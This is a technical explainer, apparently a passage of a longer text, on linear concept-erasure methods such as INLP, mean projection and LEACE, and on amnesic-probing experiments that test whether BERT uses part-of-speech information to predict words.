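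The means of k classes have at most k − 1 independent differences, so removing twelve tags deletes at most 11 dimensions in total, compared with up to 12 in every round of INLP. The differences are usually not perpendicular, so projecting them out one at a time can bring back part of a direction already removed. It is safer to compute the whole subspace they span and delete it at once.

In Haghighatkhah and colleagues' tests on GloVe, one mean projection hid gender from a linear classifier, while INLP took 10 to 15 rounds. They also explained why INLP had improved the vectors in its original experiments on SimLex-999, a test of how well the similarity between word vectors matches human judgements. INLP had raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. When they added random projections after the mean projection, they obtained the same kind of improvement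 as INLP. The gain therefore probably came from deleting many directions, whatever they contained, and had little to do with gender, though someone who used INLP alone could easily have attributed it to the removal of gender.

### When no linear classifier can succeed

Mean projection makes the class means equal, but it isn't obvious that this defeats every linear classifier rather than just the ones that someone happens to train. *LEACE* (2023) supplies the proof. Let X be the representation of a randomly chosen word, and let Z be its tag, written as a list of k numbers with a 1 for the correct tag and 0 elsewhere. These three conditions are equivalent:

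- X is linearly guarded for Z, meaning that no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's scores (cross-entropy is one).
- Every class has the same mean vector, E[X | Z = j] = E[X].
- The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which holds the covariance of each number in X with each number in Z, is zero.

The equivalence of the last two follows from the definition of covariance, since

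Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

Every tag has a positive probability, so the left side is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

To get from equal means to guardedness, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear classifier with scores AX + b and a convex loss L. Among words with tag j,

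E[L(AX + b, j) | Z = j] ≥ L(A·E[X | Z = j] + b, j) = L(A·E[X] + b, j).

The last expression is the loss of a classifier that returns the scores A·E[X] + b for every word. Averaging over the tags shows that the original classifier does no better than this constant one. A linear classifier does at least as well when each word's representation is replaced by its class mean, and if the class means are equal, it then cannot tell the tags apart.

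The converse is easiest to see with cross-entropy. The best constant classifier gives each tag its overall frequency, P(Z = j). If we start there and ask how the loss would change with the weights for tag j, the gradient is

P(Z = j) · (E[X] − E[X | Z = j]).

If a class mean differs from the overall mean, a small change to the weights lowers the loss. Guardedness therefore requires all the class means to be equal.

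The theorem covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number. For nouns, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. For verbs, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the other 10%. The outliers bring both means to zero, so the number is linearly guarded and logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But a rule that labels positive numbers as nouns and negative numbers as verbs is still right 90% of the time.

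Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised this sensitivity to outliers and proposed a variant that replaces the means with Tukey medians. A Tukey median is a point chosen so that any plane through it leaves as many points as possible on both sides. They proved that, with this variant, even the best linear classifier must mislabel at least about one word in every d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions. For BERT that is only one word in 769, and computing the medians in so many dimensions takes a great deal of computation. They recommend ordinary mean projection in practice.

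Guardedness is also averaged over the whole dataset, so it may not hold within a subset. Suppose nouns lie to the right of adjectives after a determiner and equally far to the left elsewhere, and each class occurs equally often in both contexts. The two classes then have the same overall mean, but a linear classifier trained only on words that follow determiners can tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the same problem in their 2020 work on biographies, where a dataset could be guarded for gender as a whole but not among nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes guardedness over the whole dataset from a stricter condition that must hold within each subgroup.

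### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) starts from the observation that the theorem leaves some freedom. An edit of the form r(x) = Mx + c changes the cross-covariance to MΣ_XZ. It therefore guards the tag exactly when MΣ_XZ = 0, which means that M has to send the directions between the class means to zero. The theorem places no restriction on what M does to the other directions, or on where the edited vectors end up. Mean projection moves each vector straight along the deleted directions. LEACE looks for the matrix that guards the tag with the smallest mean squared change, and the solution is

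r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

Here W is a whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of Σ. Multiplying the centred data by W makes their coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, which contains the directions in which the whitened class means differ. Read from right to left, the formula centres x, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with the tag, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x.

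In the example, the mean is already zero, and the calculation goes as follows (decimals rounded).

- W has rows (0.79, −0.21) and (−0.21, 0.79).
- Coding the tag as z = ±1, the cross-covariance is (1, 0), and whitening turns it into (0.79, −0.21).
- Q, the projection onto that direction, has rows (0.93, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.07).
- W⁺QW has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0), so the part to subtract is (x₁ − x₂/2, 0).

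LEACE therefore maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂). Both LEACE and mean projection delete x₁, but LEACE replaces it with x₂/2, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. x₂ helps predict x₁ because they share the property a. The mean squared change is 1.5, down from 2 with mean projection.

In the general case, LEACE likewise rebuilds each number in the vector, as well as it can, from combinations that don't correlate with the tag. Because it does this separately for each number, the solution is optimal however the numbers are weighted against each other. Of all guarding edits, it also changes the output of any fixed linear readout the least on average, which is useful when the later part of the model is frozen.

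*LEACE* also describes an oracle version of the edit, which needs each word's true tag when it is applied. It subtracts the mean of the word's class and adds the overall mean. In the example, it subtracts 1 from x₁ for nouns and adds 1 for verbs, which leaves exactly (a, a + b), the original vector without the category. An experimenter could use this version on a treebank, which supplies the tags, but not on untagged text.

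The ideal result in the example is (a, a + b). The last column gives each method's mean squared distance from this result, which combines damage to a and b with any leftover category information.

| Method | Edited vector | Mean squared change | Best accuracy afterwards | Distance from ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, 2(x₁ + 2x₂)/5) | 1.2 | 61% | 0.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 50% | 3 |
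| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| LEACE, oracle version | (x₁ − z, x₂) | 1 | 50% | 0 |

One round of INLP makes a smaller edit than mean projection or ordinary LEACE, but only because it leaves part of the category in place. Running INLP until the category is fully removed does by far the most damage. The example exaggerates this because it has no spare dimensions. In a more realistic comparison from the *LEACE* paper, with 18 tags, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE deleted 17.

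Whitening also explains the earlier disagreement about how many directions a property occupies. If we whiten the example's data before running INLP, the classifier's direction coincides with the difference between the class means, and INLP finishes in one round instead of two. Undoing the whitening afterwards gives exactly the LEACE edit. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) proves that, in general, the number of INLP rounds depends on the choice of coordinates. A long run of INLP on part-of-speech tags is therefore not evidence that a model spreads the tags over many dimensions. Linear information about k tags never occupies more than k − 1 dimensions.

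Mean projection needs only the class means, but LEACE also needs the full covariance matrix, which for BERT has about 295,000 distinct entries. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that an edit computed from these estimates guarantees guardedness only on the sample used to compute them. A researcher should therefore fit the edit on one set of sentences and train a fresh probe on edited vectors from other sentences.

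LEACE can also lengthen a vector. In the example, it sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 1), whereas an orthogonal projection, such as mean projection, never increases length. This can cause problems in concept scrubbing, where LEACE edits every layer in turn. If the edit increases the total variance, *LEACE* mixes the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection to bring the variance back to its original level. Both matrices send Σ_XZ to zero, so any mixture of them does too, and the tag stays guarded.

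### Adversarial and spectral removal

Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) proposed relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), which treats removal as a game between a linear classifier and a projection that deletes a fixed number of dimensions. The classifier's weights change to lower the loss, and the projection changes to raise it. For linear regression, the exact solution is to delete the covariance direction Xᵀy. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the researchers found no formula and used gradient steps.

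Projections are awkward to optimise in this way because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE enlarges the set to include all such averages, which are the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. It takes a gradient step on the classifier, then one on the matrix, and then moves the matrix back to the nearest member of the enlarged set. In the two-number example, only one orthogonal projection of rank 1 hides the category, so a successful run of R-LACE would have to give the same result as mean projection, (0, x₂). The theorem makes the game largely unnecessary for linear removal, since it identifies the directions to remove without any training.

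*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduces spectral attribute removal (SAL). SAL applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ to find perpendicular directions in the representation, ordered by how strongly they covary with the tags, and deletes the top few. Shao and colleagues stop deleting directions once the next singular value is smaller than the first by a chosen factor.

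The theorem guarantees that the tag is guarded if SAL deletes every direction with a nonzero singular value. If SAL stops earlier, some differences between class means remain, and a linear classifier can still use them. Each column of Σ_XZ is the difference between a class mean and the overall mean, multiplied by the class frequency, so full removal with SAL deletes the same subspace as mean projection. *LEACE* points out that the two methods are identical when there are two classes.

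### Keeping other information intact

Apart from INLP, the methods that guarantee guardedness differ only in what they put in place of the deleted directions. Whether this difference matters depends on how the edited vectors are used. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove that if two projections delete the same subspace but send the vectors to different places, a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors, without any penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions in both cases. In the example, the vector is (0, x₂) after mean projection and (x₂/2, x₂) after LEACE. Both depend only on x₂, so a retrained classifier can adjust its weights to make up the difference.

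The language model in a removal experiment is not retrained this way. If a later weight is applied to x₁, its input is now either 0 or x₂/2, so the model's output depends on the removal method. Comparing removal methods with retrained classifiers, as is common in work on fairness, can therefore miss differences that matter when the model is frozen.

For frozen models, Holstege and colleagues add a second condition to the removal. Let Y be some information that the experimenter wants to protect. Their method, which they call SPLICE, finds the matrix M with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies both

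MΣ_XZ = 0 and MΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first condition guards the tag, and the second keeps the covariance between the representation and Y exactly as it was. (Later papers, such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), call the method SPLINCE.)

Suppose we want to protect the property a in the example. Its covariance with the vector is (1, 1), so the matrix has to send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged. The only matrix that does both maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). A later weight applied to the first number now responds to a with full strength, as it did before the edit, whereas after LEACE it responds with half strength. But the first number now also contains all of b, which it didn't originally. The mean squared change is 2, against 1.5 for LEACE, and the distance from the ideal vector is 1, against 0.5 for LEACE. SPLICE therefore preserves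 the average response to a protected property better than LEACE does, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the vector as a whole better.

The protected information, Y, also has to be separable from the tag. If Y were the identity of the next word, so as to protect everything that helps the model predict it, the directions that covary with Y would almost certainly fill the entire space, because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and the representations have only a few hundred dimensions. The second condition would then forbid any edit, which contradicts the first. Y therefore has to be narrower, such as grammatical number. Even number can be protected only when the tags are coarse, because the fine Penn Treebank tags for nouns include number.

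## The first removal experiments on BERT

In *When Bert Forgets How To POS* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues were the first to test BERT's dependence on part of speech by removing that information from its representations. A journal version, *Amnesic Probing*, appeared in 2021 with some revised numbers. In a talk that year, Elazar and colleagues reasoned that a model uses a feature for its predictions if and only if removing the feature from its representations changes the model's behaviour.

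Both halves of the rule need further checks, because almost any damage to a vector changes the predictions, whatever the damaged part contained, and a model may be able to recompute a removed feature. The researchers therefore added two controls, and the strength of their evidence depends largely on what those controls can rule out.

### Design and controls

The researchers tested BERT-base for six properties. Two were part-of-speech labels, one using 12 coarse tags and the other 45 fine ones. The third was each word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on (41 labels), and the fourth was its named-entity label (19 labels for names of people, organisations and so on). The last two were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one. The part-of-speech and grammatical-relation labels came from a treebank of newspaper text, and the rest came from OntoNotes, another annotated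 corpus.

The main test had four steps.

1. The researchers ran the sentences through BERT and took each word's vector after the last layer. In the masked setting, they hid one word at a time and took the vector at the mask.
2. They applied iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to the vectors of 100,000 randomly chosen tokens, with support vector machines as the classifiers. They stopped when a new classifier came within one percentage point of the majority guess on held-out text.
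3. They projected the vectors and passed them to BERT's output layer, which they left unchanged.
4. They measured the change in word accuracy and the KL divergence.

Linear removal suits the last layer well because of what comes after it. The output layer gives each word w the score

e_w · h + b_w,

where h is the representation, e_w is the word's output vector and b_w is a constant. It has no hidden units that could recover the tag from a nonlinear pattern.

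The random-direction control measures how much accuracy BERT loses when directions are removed regardless of what they encode. For each property, the researchers projected out as many random directions as INLP had removed. If BERT was clearly more accurate after the random removal than after removal of the property, they concluded that the property's directions mattered for word prediction. If the two accuracies were close, they didn't attribute the loss to the property.

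The gold-label restoration test checks whether INLP removed anything besides the property. Removing grammatical relations, for example, might also delete information about a word's position, since the two are correlated. The researchers gave each label its own vector of 32 numbers and appended the correct label's vector to each edited representation. They then retrained the output layer on these longer vectors and kept the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returned to its original level, they took the missing label to be enough to explain the loss. (They call this the selectivity control.)

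### Accuracy after removal

The journal version gives these results for parts of speech and phrase boundaries. The last four columns are word-prediction accuracies, in percent.

| Property | Setting | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Before | After removal | After random removal | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse POS | unmasked | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
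| Coarse POS | masked | 240 | 84.40 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
| Fine POS | unmasked | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Fine POS | masked | 675 | 78.32 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Phrase start | unmasked | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase start | masked | 35 | 85.53 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | unmasked | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |
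| Phrase end | masked | 52 | 83.21 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

Removing coarse part of speech lowered unmasked accuracy by 32.2 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by 4.5. Masked accuracy fell by 23.7 and 2.4 points, respectively. KL divergence for masked words was 3.36 after removing part of speech and 0.45 after random removal. Elazar and colleagues also measured masked accuracy after each round of INLP and found a consistent gap between the two kinds of removal. They concluded that BERT uses part of speech to predict words.

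The random-direction control deletes the same number of directions as INLP, but not the same information. Linear information about 12 tags occupies at most 11 dimensions, so INLP deleted at least 253 more directions than it needed to. The control accounts for these extra directions only if deleting them affects BERT no more than deleting random ones. That seems doubtful, because INLP selected them for some remaining correlation with the tags, and they may carry information about words that most random directions lack.

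The results for fine tags are much harder to interpret. In the unmasked setting, removing fine-tag information eliminated 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing that many random directions already reduced accuracy to 56.47%, while removing the tag information reduced it to 12.31%. This difference is between two badly damaged models, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not find it when they repeated the test with INLP. The problem is even more extreme for grammatical relations. In the masked setting, INLP removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the vector has. Accuracy was 4.67% after both targeted and random removal, because nothing was left to distinguish one position from another.

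### Copying a visible word

In the unmasked setting, BERT can see the word it has to predict and mostly copies it, so it doesn't need the word's part of speech. If the word is "suit", the right answer is "suit" whether it is a noun or a verb.

Removing part of speech interferes with copying anyway. INLP's projection matrix P is symmetric, so

e_w · (Ph) = (Pe_w) · h.

Deleting directions from the representation therefore has the same effect as deleting them from the output vector of every word in the vocabulary. The directions that separate determiners from nouns also help separate "the" from "dog". Without them, the output vectors of those two words become more alike, and BERT is more likely to confuse them. A model that copied words perfectly without using grammar could lose accuracy in the same way.

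Masking takes away the word to be copied but not the overlap between category and word identity, because the equation holds in both settings.

An appendix to the preprint gives some idea of how much this overlap matters. Elazar and colleagues assigned arbitrary tags to word types, as Hewitt and Liang had done for probes, and used INLP to remove the directions that predicted those tags. In the masked setting, this harmed word prediction more than removing random directions did, but less than removing real linguistic properties did.

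They considered this a poor control because removing arbitrary tags deletes word identity, which a language model needs. But the comparison is useful because removing real parts of speech also deletes some word identity. It suggests that lost word identity explains part of the harm, and that the real tags matter beyond that. I would give this comparison more weight than the one with random directions, although arbitrary tags may not overlap with word identity as much as grammatical ones do.

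### Giving the labels back

Restoring gold labels raised masked accuracy for coarse tags to 66.49%, well above the 56.98% that BERT achieved before any removal. If the removal had taken only the category and the labels had restored only that, accuracy should have returned to 56.98%. The labels evidently added information that BERT never had, since they are always right, while a probe recovers a masked word's coarse tag from the intact vector 84.40% of the time.

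Suppose the text is "the dog barked" followed by a masked word, and the correct answer is "loudly". BERT might give "and" a probability of 0.40, "loudly" 0.35 and "at" 0.25, and so choose the wrong word. If the output layer is then given a label marking the hidden word as an adverb, it can rule out "and" and "at". The label could therefore improve accuracy even if the removal had also destroyed a good deal of unrelated information, and the improvement could hide that loss.

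In the masked test on grammatical relations, INLP deleted the entire vector. Adding the gold labels then raised word-prediction accuracy from 4.67% to 20.46%, so the retrained output layer could predict about one word in five from the word's grammatical relation alone.

A fairer baseline is an intact vector with the gold label appended and the output layer retrained. In a footnote on the unmasked results, Elazar and colleagues report that this raises the original accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so the baseline is about 97% to 98%. The restored score for coarse tags, 97.26%, is within that range, but the score for fine tags, 92.68%, is about 5 points short. The label helps more in the masked setting, so the baseline there should be further above the original accuracy. Without knowing how far, we can't tell whether 66.49% is a full recovery.

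The score also depends on the retraining. In the preprint, the score for masked coarse tags after restoration was 59.79%, although the accuracies before and after removal were the same as in the journal version. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the masked test with three removal methods, the restored scores were all between about 62% and 67%, regardless of how much damage the removal had done.

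The test is more informative when accuracy does not recover. In the unmasked setting, restoring grammatical relations brought accuracy back only to 73.78%, about 20 points below the original, so INLP must have removed other information that BERT needed. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of directions removed. It would help to also retrain the output layer on the edited vectors without any labels, to separate the benefit of the labels from that of retraining.

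### Phrase boundaries and the value of a probe

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example in these experiments of information that BERT encodes but doesn't appear to use at the layer tested. Linear probes identified the start of a phrase with 85.12% accuracy and the end with 83.09%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Removing this information from the last layer improved unmasked word accuracy by 0.21 and 0.32 points, respectively. Since accuracy didn't fall, the result doesn't depend on whether removing random directions is a fair control.

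In the masked setting, removing phrase starts lowered BERT's performance by 0.82 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.52, both slightly more than random removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in the network. Their layer tests give this some support, since the largest effects in the masked setting were at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and layer 6 for phrase ends.

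Across the six properties, the paper reports no correlation between probe accuracy and word accuracy after removal. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.086 (printed in the paper as 8.5), with a p-value of 0.871. The phrase-boundary result alone shows that a decodable property need not affect the output. The correlation adds little, because six properties are too few to estimate it precisely.

The result also depends on how we score the probe. The named-entity probe's accuracy of 93.53% is only 7.44 points higher than the 86.09% achieved by always guessing the majority class. If we rank the properties by the probe's improvement over the majority guess instead, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy is about 0.77. Even this correlation is not statistically significant with six data points, but it is far from zero.

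Ranking the properties by loss in unmasked accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions INLP removed, from grammatical relations (738 directions) down to phrase ends (22). We would expect some of this match if important properties also take more rounds to remove. But the number of directions also grows with the number of labels, so we can't use the ranking to determine which property BERT depends on most. Elazar and colleagues don't claim that it shows this, and they name the unequal amount of deletion as an unsolved problem.

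### Which words suffer

The loss for coarse tags differs greatly between word classes, which the average doesn't show. In the table below, the first four columns of figures show results for masked words of each class after the researchers removed all 12 tags at once. For the last column, they removed only the distinction between that class and all other words, then measured the loss over the whole test set.

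| Class | Before (%) | After random removal (%) | After removal of all tags (%) | Loss (points) | Overall loss from removing one distinction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.40 | 95.71 | 18.74 | 77.66 | 1.72 |
| Conjunction | 78.01 | 72.94 | 4.28 | 73.73 | 2.69 |
| Determiner | 82.29 | 83.53 | 16.64 | 65.66 | 5.94 |
| Pronoun | 70.29 | 61.93 | 33.23 | 37.06 | 2.02 |
| Adposition | 73.80 | 72.21 | 37.86 | 35.93 | 3.58 |
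| Punctuation | 80.71 | 81.02 | 47.03 | 33.68 | 3.86 |
| Adverb | 39.84 | 34.11 | 23.71 | 16.14 | 1.34 |
| Adjective | 46.41 | 42.63 | 34.56 | 11.85 | 1.03 |
| Verb | 46.72 | 44.85 | 34.99 | 11.73 | 1.38 |
| Noun | 42.91 | 38.94 | 34.26 | 8.65 | 1.19 |
| Numeral | 40.32 | 40.19 | 33.41 | 6.91 | 1.10 |

After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT lost about four fifths of its correct answers on determiners but only one fifth on nouns. Almost half of the loss on nouns also occurred after random removal, so less than 5 points of it can be attributed to part of speech. Random removal slightly improved BERT's accuracy on determiners.

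Elazar and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the classes. English has few determiners, so predicting that the hidden word is a determiner narrows the options to "the", "a" and a handful of others. Predicting a noun still leaves thousands of candidates, which BERT has to narrow down using other information, such as the topic of the sentence.

Large losses on function words (determiners, conjunctions and other mainly grammatical words) do not show that BERT first works out the category and then picks a word, because the overlap between category and word identity would produce much the same pattern. When a class has only a few common members, knowing the class does much to identify the word. Removing the determiner directions therefore takes away much of what identifies "the", whereas a noun keeps most of what distinguishes it from other nouns.

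In examples that the researchers inspected after the removal, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of" and "final" instead of "a". To measure this shift towards content words, they ran an automatic tagger on BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the removal and 3,982 (31%) afterwards. Random removal can't have caused a shift this large, since it left accuracy on these three classes between 73% and 84%. The kind of error is more informative than the number of errors, because a model that has lost part-of-speech information would be expected to confuse one class with another.

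Some of the substitutes, such as "rotate", are odd, though. A model that was merely unsure of the part of speech would probably predict frequent words, many of which are function words. The odd substitutes may be a sign that the edited vectors were unlike anything the output layer had received in training.

The single-label tests are consistent with the losses by class. Using 60 rounds of INLP to remove the distinction between determiners and other words lowered overall accuracy by 5.94 points. Doing the same for nouns lowered it by 1.19 points, not much more than the 0.5 to 0.9 points lost to random removal. These figures average over all words, so a rare class can't have a large effect. That is probably why removing the particle distinction had a relatively small effect, but it doesn't explain the result for nouns, which are the most common class.

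### Removing the tags from earlier layers

To test the other layers, the researchers fitted INLP to the vectors of one layer, applied the resulting projection to them, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They did not edit the special tokens that BERT adds to mark the boundaries of a text. They then trained new probes on the later layers to see whether the tags could be decoded again, and measured the effect on word accuracy.

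In the unmasked setting, probes could often recover the removed tags from later layers. After removal from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below their usual accuracy for coarse tags. After removal from the upper layers, they scored 16.57 to 46.39 points below it. In the talk, Elazar and colleagues call the first case reversible removal and the second irreversible removal.

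A plausible explanation for the recovery is that BERT's later layers recompute the tag from the word itself or from its neighbours, provided enough layers remain. INLP hides the tag from linear classifiers, but these layers are nonlinear, and the vector may still identify the word.

The masked setting showed the opposite pattern, with less recovery after removal from the lower layers. When the researchers removed coarse tags from layer 2, probes on the later layers scored only 32.7% to 42.1%, not far above the 31.76% from always guessing the most common tag. A masked position contains no word from which to derive the tag. The lasting loss also suggests that the edit affected the visible words' vectors, since later layers could otherwise have recovered the information from context.

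Later layers can recover information removed from an earlier one. This undermines the second half of the rule from the talk, that a model doesn't use a property if removing it hardly changes the output. If removing part of speech from layer 4 hardly changes the output, BERT may still recompute it in a later layer and use it in layer 8. A null result therefore applies only to the linearly encoded information at the edited layer.

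In the unmasked setting, removing coarse tags lowered word accuracy most at layer 11, by 40.99 points. At some other layers, removal improved accuracy. In the masked setting, the largest effects were around layer 3 and at layer 12. These layers don't match the ones where the tags are easiest to decode. Probes on unmasked vectors scored above 80% at every layer, while probes on masked vectors did well only towards the top.

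Elazar and colleagues contrast the unmasked result with Tenney and colleagues' finding that part of speech comes early in BERT, but note that the earlier work used the 24-layer model. The two findings are compatible, since a tag may be decodable in early layers and have its largest effect on the output in much later ones.

Copying may also explain the peak at layer 11. If BERT rebuilds the identity of the current word in its top layers, as Voita and colleagues found in their masked model, removing part of speech from layer 11 disrupts this reconstruction with only one layer left to repair it. The peaks in the masked setting are more naturally connected with prediction from context. BERT may be using the categories of the visible words at layer 3 and its expectation about the hidden word at layer 12, but the experiment doesn't separate these two uses.

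Effect sizes aren't comparable between settings, because the researchers did not control for the number of directions removed. Even the layer where the effect peaks can depend on the removal method. In a later test on unmasked BERT, *LEACE* also found the largest effect at layer 11 with its own method, but at layer 6 with INLP.

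## Repeating the removal test with less damage, from BERT to LLaMA

Linear information about 12 tags fits into 11 dimensions, but the first experiments on BERT deleted at least 240 to remove it. Mean projection and LEACE delete only as many dimensions as necessary, so rerunning the test with them shows how much of the original effect came from deleting the extra dimensions. In 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied INLP, mean projection and LEACE to the last layer of BERT-base, using the original treebank split of 39,832 training and 1,700 test sentences. They tested only coarse part of speech, fine part of speech and grammatical relations, because the data for phrase boundaries and named entities were no longer available.

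### Three methods on the same test

Before any removal, BERT predicts 56.98% of the words correctly in the masked setting. The table gives its accuracy after removal, along with the researchers' count of the directions removed.

| Tags | Method | Directions | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) | KL divergence after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | INLP | 240 | 33.29 | 54.29 | 3.10 |
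| Coarse | Mean projection | 12 | 48.56 | 56.87 | 0.86 |
| Coarse | LEACE | 12 | 50.44 | 56.74 | 0.50 |
| Fine | INLP | 900 | 13.94 | 4.67 | 6.08 |
| Fine | Mean projection | 45 | 34.20 | 56.69 | 2.09 |
| Fine | LEACE | 45 | 37.60 | 56.58 | 1.37 |

Removing coarse tags with INLP lowers performance by 23.7 points, the same as in the original experiment. LEACE lowers it by 6.5 points, so the more precise method reduces the estimate by about 72%. Subtracting the drop from random removal barely changes this, giving 21.0 points for INLP and 6.3 for LEACE. Mean projection lowers performance by 8.4 points. It hides the tags from linear classifiers no better than LEACE does, so the extra 1.9-point drop presumably comes from losing other information, which LEACE partly rebuilds from the directions it keeps.

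The smaller losses might mean that the newer methods removed less of the tag information. To check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues trained fresh probes on the edited vectors, which the original design didn't include. On unmasked vectors, the probes recovered coarse tags with 33.91% accuracy after INLP, 24.06% after mean projection and 25.87% after LEACE, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common tag. Incomplete removal therefore doesn't explain the result for coarse tags. For fine tags, probes scored about 16% after mean projection and LEACE, against 13.22% for the majority guess. Linear guardedness allows probes to score slightly above the majority guess on new sentences, but a little fine-tag information may have survived.

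The unmasked results show a similar reduction. LEACE lowers accuracy from 94.12% to 90.18% for coarse tags, and mean projection lowers it to 86.87%. INLP gave 72.95% in this run but 61.92% in the original, an 11-point difference with the same method and data.

### Why INLP failed on the fine tags

With fine tags, random removal did more harm than INLP, so by the rules of amnesic probing, the test found no dependence on fine part of speech, although Elazar and colleagues had found one. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors such as the starting weights, which affect how many rounds INLP needs.

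Their other measurements suggest a simpler reason. The 900 directions that INLP found were largely redundant, so removing them lowered the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions it occupies) by only 440, from 760. Random directions are almost never redundant, so removing 900 of them deletes all 768 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors was 0.47 after INLP and −0.03 after random removal. Accuracy after random removal was 4.67%, exactly what Elazar and colleagues obtained when they deleted the whole vector in their masked test on grammatical relations. The control therefore compared a badly damaged vector with an empty one, and its result is not evidence for or against a dependence on fine part of speech.

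The rank figures are rough. In the unmasked test on coarse tags, mean projection appeared to raise the rank by 17, which no projection can do in exact arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the projection removed noise. Another possible cause is the way NumPy calculates rank, which is to count the singular values above a threshold proportional to the largest one. Deleting a dominant direction lowers that threshold, so more of the small values count. The cosine similarities don't have this problem and support the same conclusion about the control.

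Removing fine tags does have an effect, of 22.8 points with mean projection and 19.4 points with LEACE. Part of this effect comes from removing coarse-tag information as well. Each fine tag belongs to one coarse tag, so equalising the means of the fine classes also equalises those of the coarse classes. Removing only the coarse tags with LEACE has an effect of 6.5 points, which leaves 12.8 points, about two thirds of the fine-tag effect, for distinctions within the coarse classes. Some of these distinctions are grammatical, such as singular and plural, but others barely involve categories. The Penn Treebank has one tag just for commas and another just for the word "to", so removing either tag amounts to removing information about one word.

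### A control of the right size

Removing 12 random directions from BERT lowers its score by 0.2 points or less, compared with 6.5 points for LEACE, but the random removal is also a much smaller edit. For an orthogonal projection, the squared cosine between the original and the edited vector is the share of the vector's squared length that remains. Mean projection left a cosine of 0.88 for coarse tags in the masked setting, so it deleted about 23% of the squared length, while removing 12 random directions out of 768 deletes under 2%.

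The 240 random directions used as the control for INLP give a fairer comparison. Removing them changed the vectors more (cosine 0.83) than mean projection (0.88) or LEACE (0.93) did, yet lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. LEACE's edit for fine tags (0.86) was also smaller than this random edit, but it lowered accuracy by 19.4 points. Removing the directions that separate the tags therefore harms word prediction much more than the size of the edit would explain. The result for coarse tags is weaker when measured by KL divergence, which was 0.50 for LEACE and 0.49 for the larger random edit, so much of the random edit's effect on the probabilities did not change the top prediction.

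Researchers can also match the control to the edit in advance. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes LEACE edits for negation, sentiment and entailment in BERT-base, with "energy-matched" random edits as the control. Each edit is scored by how much it shrinks the distance between minimal pairs (sentences that differ only in the concept). At layer 11, removing negation shrank this distance by about 10%, while the random edit shrank it by 0.1%. However, the LEACE edits passed just 8 of 11 checks that they affected only the intended concept.

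Restoring gold labels is less useful for judging the methods. In the unmasked setting, restored accuracy for coarse tags was 96.56% after INLP, 96.80% after mean projection and 96.79% after LEACE, even though INLP had lowered accuracy by about 21 points and LEACE by only 4. The scores differ more for grammatical relations, where accuracy returned to 87.06% after INLP and to almost 97% after the other two. The test can detect severe collateral damage but misses the damage INLP did with coarse tags.

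### Which words still suffer

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke down the coarse-tag results by word class. The baselines average about 57%, so these appear to be masked results. The classes are very small; for example, every percentage for nouns matches a whole number of words out of 117. The second column below gives the smallest class size that fits all the percentages in each row. The last three columns give the loss in percentage points, where negative numbers are improvements.

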